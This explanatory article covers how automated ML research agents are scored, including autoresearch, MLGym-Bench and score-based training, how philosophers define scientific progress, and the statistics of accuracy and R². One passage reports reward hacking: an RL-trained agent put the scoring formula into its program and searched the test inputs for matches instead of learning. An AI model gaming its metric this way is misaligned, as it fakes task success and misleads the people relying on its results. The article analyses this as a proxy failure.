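# Task metrics as proxies for scientific progress in automated machine learning research

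## How AI research agents are scored

In machine learning, programs learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most research in the field consists of changing how a model learns, training it again and checking whether it improved. For the past few years, researchers have been handing parts of this work to AI systems. A *research agent* is an AI system, nearly always built on a large language model, that proposes changes to machine learning code, runs the experiments itself and uses the results to choose its next step.

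A short program usually scores an AI research agent by running what the agent produced and computing one number, called the *task metric*. This might be the share of images a new model labels correctly, or the seconds an algorithm needs to finish. Researchers rarely want this number for its own sake. Their goal is a method that works beyond the test at hand, or an explanation of why it works, and nobody knows a quick way to compute whether they have achieved that. The metric therefore serves as a *proxy*, a quantity that researchers measure in place of another that matters more but is harder to measure.

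### The loop

Whoever sets the task supplies a description in plain language, some working code and a scoring script. The working code already solves the task after a fashion. Its score is the *baseline*, the mark the agent has to beat, though an earlier published method can play the same part. Then the loop starts:

1. The agent reads the description, the code and usually the scoring script, which it may look at but not alter.
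2. It edits the code. It makes the model larger, say, or changes how fast it learns.
3. It runs the code, and a model trains.
4. The scoring script tests the trained model and returns a number.
5. If the number beats the best one so far, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the earlier version. Either way it goes back to step 2, until the time or the money runs out.

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) defines a task as a tuple T = (q, d, C, V), where q is the description, d the dataset, C the starter code and V an evaluator that maps any submission to a real number s. The agent may submit many times, and the run's score is that of its best submission: s* = max V(a), taken over every submission a. Two runs with the same s* are equal under this definition, even if one agent worked out why its change helped and the other found it by chance.

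The scoring script needs data that the model was not trained on, because a model can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore set aside a *validation set* for choosing between solutions and a *test set*, held back until the end, for scoring the chosen one. They need a separate test set because the solution that scores best out of a hundred on the validation set will owe part of its lead to a chance fit with those examples. Agent benchmarks follow this practice inconsistently. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on seven tasks, three using held-out test data and four using validation data.

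Training also involves chance, because the model's starting values and the order of the training data are random. The *seed* is the number that fixes those random choices. Changing only the seed shifts the score a little, so a small gain over the baseline may be luck. Kampa and colleagues therefore ran every agent five times on every task and reported the average and the spread.

### autoresearch

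*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public code repository, is the simplest version of the loop. It has three files that matter. `prepare.py` downloads and prepares the text and contains the scoring function, and it stays unchanged. `train.py` holds a complete small language model and its training procedure in about 630 lines, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md`, which the human edits, contains the agent's instructions in ordinary prose.

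Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor, which allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. The fixed time also makes it fair to compare models of different sizes. A bigger model learns more from each step but completes fewer steps, so it scores better only if the extra learning per step outweighs the lost steps. Karpathy notes the drawback that scores from different kinds of machine can't be compared, since a faster processor does more training in five minutes.

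The score is *validation bits per byte*, or val_bpb. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the metric measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next in text it had not trained on. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) sets out the computation:

val_bpb = (sum of −ln p over the validation tokens) ÷ (length of those tokens in bytes × ln 2)

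Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The result is roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an agent on this task. The agent may not change the scoring function, the time budget, the amount of evaluation text, the data or the tokenizer. Most of these changes could improve the score without improving the model. A run that crashes, runs out of memory or prints no readable loss counts as a failed experiment, unless the bug is obvious and quick to fix.

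*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied the same 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The second result is more informative because the five-minute model was a stand-in for models that people would want to use, and the larger run tested whether its gains carried over. They did, at least to a model that was still fairly small. Karpathy drew the broad conclusion that agents can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or on one with a more efficient proxy, such as the score of a smaller network.

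Some critics replied that this was AutoML under a new name. AutoML is an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings, also by running many experiments against a score. According to Kahn, Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments. He has a point about the search, but the critics are right that the basic structure is the same. That structure is what matters for scoring, because both kinds of system optimize a single number.

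The loop also works on problems where no model gets trained. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote a program to match noisy speech-recognition output from Quran recitations to the right place in the text, starting from a stub that always declined to answer. The best program did about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline that engineers had refined by hand over months, and it replaced that pipeline in the live application. The reference text is fixed and known, so exact right answers exist, and the metric closely matched what the application needed. Few research tasks have both of these properties.

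### MLGym-Bench

*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, February 2025) introduces a benchmark with a wider range of metrics. The benchmark, MLGym-Bench, is a set of 13 tasks that run on MLGym, the software in which the agent works. The table gives each task's metric, the baseline score, and the best score that any of five models reached at any point in four runs.

| Task | What the agent has to improve | Metric | Baseline | Best |
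|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Prediction of sale prices | R² | 0.880 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sorting small photographs into ten classes | Accuracy | 0.497 | 0.895 |
| Fashion MNIST | Sorting pictures of clothing | Accuracy | 0.783 | 0.945 |
| MNLI | Judging how one sentence bears on another | Accuracy | 0.525 | 0.838 |
| MS-COCO | Captions for photographs | BLEU | 0.279 | 0.298 |
| Language modelling | Prediction of the next token in web text | Validation loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | 3.966 |
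| MetaMaze | Finding the way through a grid maze | Average return | 15.734 | 48.562 |
| Mountain Car | Driving a car up a steep hill | Average reward | 33.794 | 96.335 |
| Breakout | Playing a simplified arcade game | Average score | 48.817 | 71.389 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A strategy for 20 rounds against a fixed opponent | Average reward | 2.372 | 2.632 |
| Battle of the Sexes | The same, in a game of coordination | Average reward | 1.023 | 1.444 |
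| Colonel Blotto | Dividing troops between battlefields | Average reward | −0.248 | 0.576 |
| 3-SAT | A rule for choosing variables in a logic solver | Wall-clock time in seconds (lower is better) | 16.158 | 13.652 |

R² is the share of the variation in house prices that the predictions account for, and BLEU measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions that people wrote. Nathani and colleagues describe the language-modelling metric as perplexity but list validation loss in their results. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so both give the same ranking (a loss of 4.673 is a perplexity of about 107). For house prices, they name root-mean-square error as a second metric but report only R².

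In MLGym-Bench, an agent gets 50 steps per run, and each step is one command. The agent can read the scoring script but cannot edit it, and a limit on training time stops it from winning simply by building an enormous model. The `validate` command returns the current score on the test set, and the agent may call it as often as it likes. The `submit` command ends the run and records the final score. Because the agent can use test scores to guide its choices, the test set serves as a validation set, and no untouched data remains for checking the winning solution.

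The two commands also distinguish finding a good solution from submitting it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.298 on captioning, the best of any model, but its best submission in four runs scored 0.125, well below the baseline. Nathani and colleagues therefore report both kinds of score. They also combine the 13 tasks into a single score, on which OpenAI's o1-preview came first.

At least one model beat the baseline on every task, but Nathani and colleagues concluded that the models usually did so by finding better *hyperparameters*, the settings a researcher picks before training begins, such as the size of the model or the speed at which it learns. They saw no new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures, and no substantial improvements. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did rise from 0.497 to 0.895, but this large gain mostly reflects a weak baseline, since accuracy around 0.9 had been routine for years.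 The score alone also can't show whether a gain came from a new architecture or better hyperparameters. The designers aimed the benchmark only at "baseline improvement", the second-lowest of six capability levels.

That finding describes the models of early 2025. Agents have since become far stronger. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had them reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a given validation loss. After about 10,000 runs, they had cut it to 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The kind of work they did had changed less than their results. Prime Intellect found the agents very good at sweeping hyperparameters, searching for a better optimizer (the rule that updates the model during training) and combining methods.

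### Why one automatic number is attractive

Expert review is too slow for an agent that finishes twelve experiments an hour, and reviewers can misjudge whether an idea will work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier studies, which found that research ideas from language models often look convincing on paper but fail when carried out. Running the experiment and scoring the result exposes these failures. The score is also repeatable, because anyone with the same code, data and seed should get nearly the same number. Kampa and colleagues chose fixed metrics partly for these reasons, in contrast to a benchmark on which a language model grades written reports for novelty, soundness and clarity.

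A numerical score can also be used to train the agent, which is harder to do with a referee's report. The simplest way is to use the score to select which runs to train on. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 generate 555 small research tasks, complete with scoring scripts, and attempt each task up to 256 times. They kept 17,000 of about 34,000 recorded runs. Of the selection rules they compared, keeping only runs that beat the baseline worked best. Smaller models trained to imitate the kept runs raised their combined MLGym score by 6 to 9%. A generated task entered the pool if its code ran from end to end and returned a finite number. This check confirms that the script works, but not that its score measures something worth improving.

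Researchers can also use scores to train agents through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat high-reward behaviour. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used the score as the reward on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. A program that produced no valid submission received −10, plus 0.1 for each milestone it reached, such as loading the data. A valid submission received its score. The trained model, with only 3 billion parameters, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model that worked from prompts alone, by 22% on average. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because its training reward came from the same test data used to grade it at the end.

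The training also went wrong in two ways. On a task about predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, the agent settled on a simple statistical model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs did better. This happened because faster programs produce more samples in the same training time. In a training period of length T, a type of solution that the agent picks with probability π and that takes time Δt to run yields about πT/Δt samples, so a half-minute program gets sixty times as many updates as an equally likely half-hour one. Yang and colleagues multiplied each update by Δt, which cancels the bias. On another task, about finding the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment, the agent coded the scoring formula into its program and searched the test inputs for the best match, without using any machine learning.

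Compute time is the practical obstacle to training agents on task scores, because each reward requires training a model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples each, which made runs more than 13 times faster. On a set of real Kaggle contests, the resulting agents won medals at a rate 20 to 67% higher, in relative terms, than agents trained by imitation.

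Si and colleagues scored ideas with a proxy for the task metric, which was itself a proxy for scientific progress. The task was to shorten the time a small language model takes to reach a validation loss of 3.28. Runs timed to that point would have varied widely in length, so they gave each idea 25 minutes of training, used 1/loss as the reward, and measured the time to reach the target only for the best idea. An evolutionary search, in which a language model varies and combines the ideas that have scored well so far, cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 (the best human solution took 2.1). Reinforcement learning did less well. It raised the average reward of the model's ideas but not the reward of its best idea, because training shifted the model towards a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Si and colleagues argue that the best idea is the one that matters for scientific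 discovery.

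## What scientific progress is and what a proxy must preserve

Si and colleagues' view that an agent's best idea matters more than its average one depends on an assumption about what counts as scientific progress. Philosophers of science have argued over that for decades and have four main answers. They ask when a change in theories and findings improves science, and set aside other improvements such as more money and better training.

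Science can progress through a series of false theories, so progress can't simply mean discovering truths. Dellsén shows this in *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* with the history of the atom. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. Thomson found electrons inside them, Rutherford put most of the mass in a small nucleus, and Bohr gave the electrons fixed orbits. Each theory improved on the last, although all of them are strictly speaking false.

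### Four accounts of progress

Karl Popper thought that one false theory could be closer to the truth than another. On his definition, the closer theory has more true consequences and fewer false ones. In 1974 Tichý and Miller showed that this definition can't rank false theories at all, and the atom example needs exactly such a ranking. Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, still defends progress as increasing *truthlikeness*, but he measures it by similarity. If C* is the complete truth about some question, Tr(T, C*) is a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the possibilities that theory T allows resemble C*. Science progresses when it replaces T with a theory T′ for which

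Tr(T′, C*) > Tr(T, C*)

Stuart and Winters, in *Learning Curves in Orbit*, give the example of two claims about the number of people alive, which is about 8 billion. "There are 9 billion people" is false and "there are fewer than 100 billion" is true, but the false claim is more truthlike because it rules out far more wrong answers. The main problem with the measure is that it depends on the language used to state the theories, so the same step can be progress in one language and a setback in another.

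In machine learning, a theory is most naturally a claim about how learning works, such as a formula for how loss falls as models grow. On this account, a formula that fits better is progress even if its exact form is wrong. A trained model could also be treated as a theory, but of the text it predicts. Any drop in loss would then bring it closer to the truth about web text, while most of these researchers are studying learning.

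Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan defined scientific progress without reference to truth. They argued that scientists work inside a tradition, which determines which problems count, how much each one matters and what would solve it. Laudan scored a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus its *anomalies*, which are problems that a rival theory solves and it doesn't, and its conceptual problems, such as inconsistencies. Bohr's theory improved on Rutherford's because it solved the problem of why hydrogen emits radiation only at certain wavelengths. Laudan thought it an advantage that scientists can check this kind of progress, since they can't check whether a theory is true.

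Machine learning already works much like this. A benchmark is a problem that researchers have agreed on, together with a test for solutions. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cites a survey of the values stated in machine learning papers, in which performance came up in 96% of papers and generalization in 89%. Stuart and Winters interviewed 25 people in space research and found a similar outlook. The interviewees judged AI mainly by whether it solved specific problems and extended what they could do. Stuart and Winters propose that progress consists of improvement in scientific abilities.

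The standard objection to defining progress as problem-solving, without requiring truth, is that false solutions count as progress. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory of how it does this would solve a problem his tradition recognised, so it would count as progress. The equivalent in machine learning is an elegant explanation of why some trick lowers the loss, when the drop was only random variation between seeds. Problems are also hard to count. Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, which could be one solved problem or infinitely many, one for each moment. It's just as unclear whether CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST are two problems or one.

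*What is Scientific Progress?* (Bird, 2007) argues that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, which requires beliefs that are both true and justified. Bird's main example is René Blondlot, a French physicist who believed in "N-rays" because of unreliable observations. Bird says that even if N-rays had turned out to exist, Blondlot's lucky guess would not have been progress. By this standard, a researcher who announces a better method after one run with one seed has not yet made progress, even if the method really is better. *What scientific progress is not* (Rowbottom, 2010) argues instead that unjustified beliefs can be progressive too. Bird also argues that a series of false theories can add to knowledge, because each has true consequences that scientists can know, for instance that the theory holds approximately.

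In *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding*, Dellsén replaces knowledge with understanding, defining progress as scientists grasping how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. The knowledge and understanding accounts differ on cases like the storks of Berlin. Anyone who has seen the figures knows that births outside the city's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks nearby, but this correlation explains nothing about births or storks. By contrast, Einstein explained Brownian motion in 1905 with a theory of heat that was still speculative, so he added understanding before anyone had the justification that knowledge requires.

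Dellsén later made the definition more exact in *The Noetic Approach*. To understand something is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on, and science progresses when public information allows people to improve such models. For example, Huygens' law for a pendulum, T ≈ 2π√(L/g), shows how the period T depends on the length L and the gravitational acceleration g, and that it does not depend on the weight of the bob. A machine learning equivalent would be a result showing how the best learning rate depends on model size and that it hardly depends on the dataset. Bird objects that some discoveries, such as that of X-rays, were progress even though they did not reveal what anything depends on.

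### A hard case

Suppose an agent edits a training script and validation loss falls by 1%, from 4.00 to 3.96. Runs with new seeds show the same drop. Nobody can explain it, and on a second dataset the edit makes the loss slightly worse. The table applies the four accounts to this case and to three variations.

| Case | Closer to the truth? | Problem solved? | Knowledge gained? | Understanding gained? | Score |
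|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained gain that fails on a second dataset | Slightly | Doubtful | Slightly | Barely | Improves |
| Unexplained gain that transfers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Improves |
| Correct explanation, no gain | Usually | Yes | If justified | Yes | Unchanged |
| Careful negative result | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

In the original case, whether the finding counts as progress depends a lot on how the researchers word it. "This edit lowers the loss on this dataset by 1%" is true and justified by the repeated runs, so it is a small piece of knowledge and a small step towards the truth. But "This edit improves language models" is false, and anyone who accepts it because of the score has moved away from the truth.

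Laudan's sum is close to zero. The agent has improved on one recognised problem, but if the unedited script does better on the second dataset, that dataset is an anomaly for the new method and counts against it. Whether the sum is positive depends on which dataset the field cares about more.

On Dellsén's account, this case is slightly better than the stork example. The agent intervened, so if it changed only one thing, researchers now know that the loss on this dataset depends on that thing. If it made five changes at once, they don't know which of them the loss depends on.

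If the edit also works on the second dataset and on a model ten times larger, Popper, Laudan and Bird would all have clear grounds to call it progress. Karpathy's 20 changes passed a similar test when they sped up the training of a larger model. Dellsén would call such a result partial understanding. He compares it to the case of someone who can forecast storms from a barometer without knowing why it works, and who understands the weather a little, provided the forecasts hold up across many different readings. By the same standard, success on one dataset isn't enough.

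The AI might understand the change even if no human does, but on Dellsén's later definition, that understanding isn't scientific progress until someone publishes it in a form that other people can use. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that trained networks often do understand what they model, since they contain internal models that track real regularities and support reliable prediction. But Freeborn thinks this understanding falls short of the scientific ideal, partly because it is only weakly unifying.

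Next, suppose the agent correctly works out why two training settings interfere with each other, but the loss doesn't change. This is progress for Dellsén, and for Laudan too if the interference was a recognised puzzle. The truthlikeness account has a technical difficulty if the explanation follows logically from theories that researchers already accept, because adding it to those theories adds no content and Tr stays the same. Dellsén's example is Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws, which surely was progress. Niiniluoto's side answers that Newton solved a new problem, that of which theory would explain those laws.

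Finally, suppose the agent tests a popular idea on several datasets, with many seeds and proper tuning, and finds that it makes no difference. Bird can count this as knowledge. In Dellsén's similar example from physics, learning that gravitational acceleration doesn't depend on an object's mass explains nothing by itself, but it rules out every explanation that appeals to mass. Laudan can count the result only if it removes one of the field's problems, for instance by showing there was never an effect to explain. A single failed five-minute run, by contrast, may show only that the agent chose a bad setting.

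The autoresearch loop would discard the edits in the last two cases because neither beat the best score so far. It would keep the edit in the original case, which is the weakest of the four on every account except perhaps Laudan's.

### Construct validity and five questions

Psychologists call an abstract thing they measure, such as intelligence, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to measure. The same number can be a valid measure of one construct and a poor measure of another. Validation loss is a very good measure of how well a model predicts a particular body of text, but a much worse measure of research progress, since it gives the hard case and its transferable version the same 1%.

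The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) separates definitions of progress from *indicators*, the measures that help people judge whether progress has happened. Publication and citation counts can be useful indicators, but they fail as definitions because they leave out the content of the publications. A task metric also leaves out content, since a score of 3.96 is the same whatever edit produced it. This omission is no reason to stop using indicators. Laudan wanted science to pursue only goals that scientists can recognise when they approach them, but *Scientific Progress* replies that people may reasonably pursue a goal they can't check directly if they have reasonable indicators of progress towards it.

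A useful proxy can be imperfect, but it must at least preserve order, so that larger contributions to scientific progress usually score higher. It doesn't have to preserve the size of the differences, and a 2% drop in loss is not twice as much progress as a 1% drop. Whether a particular gain deserves its rank depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **Is the gain real?** It may come from a lucky seed, or from picking the best of many noisy runs. Fresh runs on untouched data can settle this, so the metric can answer this question without help from anything else.
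2. **Does it carry over to other data and scales?** Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, advises researchers to treat a record score as a result about one dataset, one protocol and one compute budget. The metric can help here as well, if someone pays for the extra runs.
3. **Is it new?** Knowledge doesn't accumulate when an agent rediscovers a published trick. Language models learn from a great deal of published research, so this can easily happen, and the score is the same either way.
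4. **Do we know what caused it?** An *ablation* removes one part of a method to see how much of the result depended on it. It provides some of the information about dependence that Dellsén's account requires, and a single final score provides none.
5. **Does it matter?** Laudan weighted problems by importance. Dellsén, writing during the pandemic, judged progress on COVID-19 more significant than equal progress on misophonia, a preoccupation with the noises other people make, and doubted that any universal rule fixes the weights. The question is easiest where the metric is itself the goal, as some researchers argue about running time.

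The answers can get worse during a run because a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

### Six levels of capability

Nathani and colleagues proposed a scale for research agents from Level 0 to Level 5. The right-hand column shows what a task metric can establish at each level. "State of the art" means the best published result.

| Level | What the agent can do | What a task metric can establish |
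|---|---|---|
| 0. Reproduction | Reproduce published papers, with or without their code | Whether the scores match |
| 1. Baseline improvement | Improve on starting code that is below the state of the art | Whether it did |
| 2. State-of-the-art achievement | Match the best result, given only the task and the literature from before that result | Whether the score matches, but not whether the agent already knew the method |
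| 3. Novel scientific contribution | Produce work worth publishing at a top conference, such as a method that sets records on several benchmarks | Only the records |
| 4. Groundbreaking contribution | Identify key questions and solve them, in work that merits a best-paper award or a conference talk | Nothing directly |
| 5. Long-term research agenda | Choose and pursue its own questions over weeks, months or years, with breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel or Turing prize | Nothing directly |

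A metric becomes less informative at higher levels because someone must choose the question before anyone can write a scoring script, and at Levels 4 and 5 choosing the question is a large part of the achievement. At Level 2 the difficulty is practical. The agent is supposed to reach the best known result without access to the paper or code behind it, but its language model may have been trained on both, and the score wouldn't show this.

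Nathani and colleagues describe the upper levels through conference acceptances, awards and prizes. These are also only indicators of progress, but they at least involve experts who read the work.

### Progress by the agent, on the task and of the field

The levels describe what an agent can do, but Level 3 and above describe it in terms of what other researchers gain from the agent's work. When people discuss scores, they often confuse an agent's progress with progress on a task or in the field. An agent makes progress when it does research tasks better than earlier agents did. There is progress on a task when someone finds a better solution than anyone had before. The field makes progress when researchers in general know, understand or can do more.

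Each can happen without the others. The large gain on CIFAR-10 showed what agents could do in early 2025, but researchers learned nothing new from it about classifying images. Si and colleagues' search nearly halved a training time but stayed far behind the best human solution, so it didn't set a record. Prime Intellect's agents beat a human record by 60 training steps. How much the field gained from that depends on the five questions, and we can't answer most of them from the score. If a company keeps a record-breaking method secret, the field gains nothing on Dellsén's later account. A published negative result can help the field without setting a record.

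A benchmark usually stands in for a practical problem, so progress on a task needs to be divided further. Qiu distinguishes *benchmark progress*, a better number on a fixed dataset, from *method progress*, a better technique under stated conditions, and *problem progress*, a better understanding or solution of the real problem. A better number can be evidence of a better technique, and a better technique can help with the real problem, but neither is guaranteed. In image restoration, Qiu argues, a method that scores somewhat lower on the benchmark may be the greater advance if it can handle images from unknown sensors.

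## Accuracy, R-squared and BLEU: scores against known answers

How strongly a better score suggests a better technique depends partly on how the scoring script computes it. For five of the 13 tasks in MLGym-Bench, the script uses accuracy, R² or BLEU to compare the agent's output with answers that people have recorded, such as what each photograph shows or what each house cost.

### Accuracy

A model that labels 9,500 of 10,000 test items correctly has an accuracy of 95%:

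accuracy = correct answers ÷ test items

The same model would have scored slightly differently if whoever built the test had happened to pick other items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool. For an accuracy p on n items it is

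SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

An accuracy of 95% on 10,000 test items has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 94.6% to 95.4%. If an agent's edit raises accuracy from 95.0% to 95.2%, the gain may be noise. Retraining with new seeds doesn't rule this out, because it measures variation from training but not from the choice of test items.

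The standard error is much larger on small tests. HumanEval, a popular programming test, has only 164 problems, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at 4 points for a model that solves half of them. The formula also requires the items to be independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about just 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this dependence, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

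Researchers can often compare two models more precisely by testing both on the same items and counting where they disagree. Suppose the old model makes 500 errors and the new one 480. If they share 400 of these, the old model alone is wrong on 100 items and the new model alone on 80. The difference of 20 items has a standard error of about √(100 + 80), or 13 items, so it could easily be chance. If they share 470 errors, the counts are 30 and 10, the standard error is about 6 items, and the gain is probably real. A leaderboard would show the same accuracies in both cases, 95.0% and 95.2%. These methods are decades old, but *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for them, reports that researchers still mostly publish scores without error bars.

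A useless model can also have a high accuracy. If 1% of a hospital's scans show a tumour, a program that answers "healthy" every time is 99% accurate. A detector that finds 80% of the tumours and raises a false alarm on 2% of the healthy scans is 97.8% accurate, so an agent that kept whichever program scored higher would discard the detector. The usual remedy is *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy within each class and gives the first program 50% and the detector 89%. The problem doesn't arise on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of test images in each of its ten classes.

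Even with balanced classes, accuracy gives all errors within a class equal weight. On CIFAR-10, calling a truck a car lowers a model's score as much as calling it a frog. The organisers of the competition on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were more lenient and allowed five guesses per image. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) shows how this goes wrong. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a list that contains that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan counts as correct. A list that omits the breed but includes two other kinds of schnauzer counts as an error, even if its remaining guesses also fit the scene. About a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, so the answer key is partly arbitrary.

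### The rebuilt test sets

The standard error is also valid only if nobody used the test items to develop the model. Researchers had broken this rule on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade by repeatedly tuning models to score better on the same images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much this had distorted the scores. They used the original image sources and labelling instructions to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then ran existing models on them. The table gives some of the results, with each model's rank among all those tested.

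| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
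| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the drop. Sampling error was too small, at about one point either way. The second was overfitting, meaning that researchers had fitted their models to the old test images. In that case the newest models, which had been through the most tuning, should have lost the most, and they lost the least. On CIFAR-10 the results followed a line:

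new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

A rise from 95% to 97% on the old test therefore went with a rise of 3.4 points on the new one. For ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Recht and colleagues settled on the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder. They had chosen images partly by how many crowd workers accepted the label, and small changes in this rule had large effects on accuracy. When they used only the images that workers accepted most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test.

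In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found out why the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images by acceptance rate, but with about ten workers per image, the measured rate was noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each. Any that land heads every time look the same as coins rigged to always land heads. Likewise, many of the new images had measured acceptance rates that were higher than their true rates by chance. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained.

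It may seem odd that the scores could move so much while the order stayed the same. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill s, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

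where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which always rises as its input rises. A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every score, but the model with the larger s still wins. The argument depends on treating skill as a single number. If one model is better at animals and another at vehicles, their order can change with the mix of images.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) put the stability of rankings to a much more severe test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible, with unrelated classes and noisy labels taken from web captions. They then trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. The best design reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Moritz Hardt, who has done much of the later work on this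 question, concludes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks, and that the scores themselves don't carry over even between similar datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree, because they see every claim based on a benchmark as a score plus some assumptions, and a claim about which model is better needs weaker assumptions than a claim about how often it will be right.

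This supports using accuracy to compare methods, but mainly when the differences are large. The nine designs in ImageNot were landmarks spread over about a decade. Among the top models on the original ImageNet test, which were only 0.4 points apart, the fourth moved to first on the rebuilt test. Many of an agent's gains are of that size. Recht and colleagues also suggest that overfitting may have stayed low because researchers tried only a few similar kinds of model. An agent that can write arbitrary code has more room to find a solution that works only on the test.

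Errors in the answer key matter more as scores approach the maximum. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work by Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that noisy labels need not change how models rank. Purely random errors lower all the scores in much the same way. But if the labellers made systematic mistakes, a model can gain by learning to repeat them. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored models against both the original labels and a more careful set. For the weaker half of the models, the two accuracies rose together. They were less closely related for the stronger models, several of which agreed with the careful labels more often than the original labels did.

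Rankings are also less stable for language models, because each company trains on its own mixture of web text and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles the test. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed. One remedy is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics questions, but the rankings largely agreed after each model had trained briefly on the task. Rankings are safer when an agent edits a training script and the data stay fixed, as was usual before language models. If the agent may download a pretrained model, its score partly reflects what that model was already trained on.

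### R-squared

Accuracy doesn't suit a task like predicting house prices, where almost no prediction is exactly right. R², also called the coefficient of determination, compares the model's errors with those of a crude rule that predicts the average price for every house:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true price, ŷ is the model's prediction, ȳ is the average of the true prices, and Σ means adding up over all the houses in the test. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average price scores 0. On the house-price task in MLGym-Bench, R² rose from 0.880 to 0.931, so the unexplained variation fell from 12.0% to 6.9% and the typical error shrank by about a quarter. The baseline was easy to beat because Nathani and colleagues used a simple linear model with little data preparation.

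R² depends on how spread out the true values are as well as on the size of the errors. Suppose a model predicts house prices with a typical error of $10,000. In a town where prices have a standard deviation of $20,000, its R² is 1 − (10,000/20,000)², or 0.75. In a town where the standard deviation is $40,000, its R² is 1 − (10,000/40,000)², or about 0.94, although its typical error is the same.

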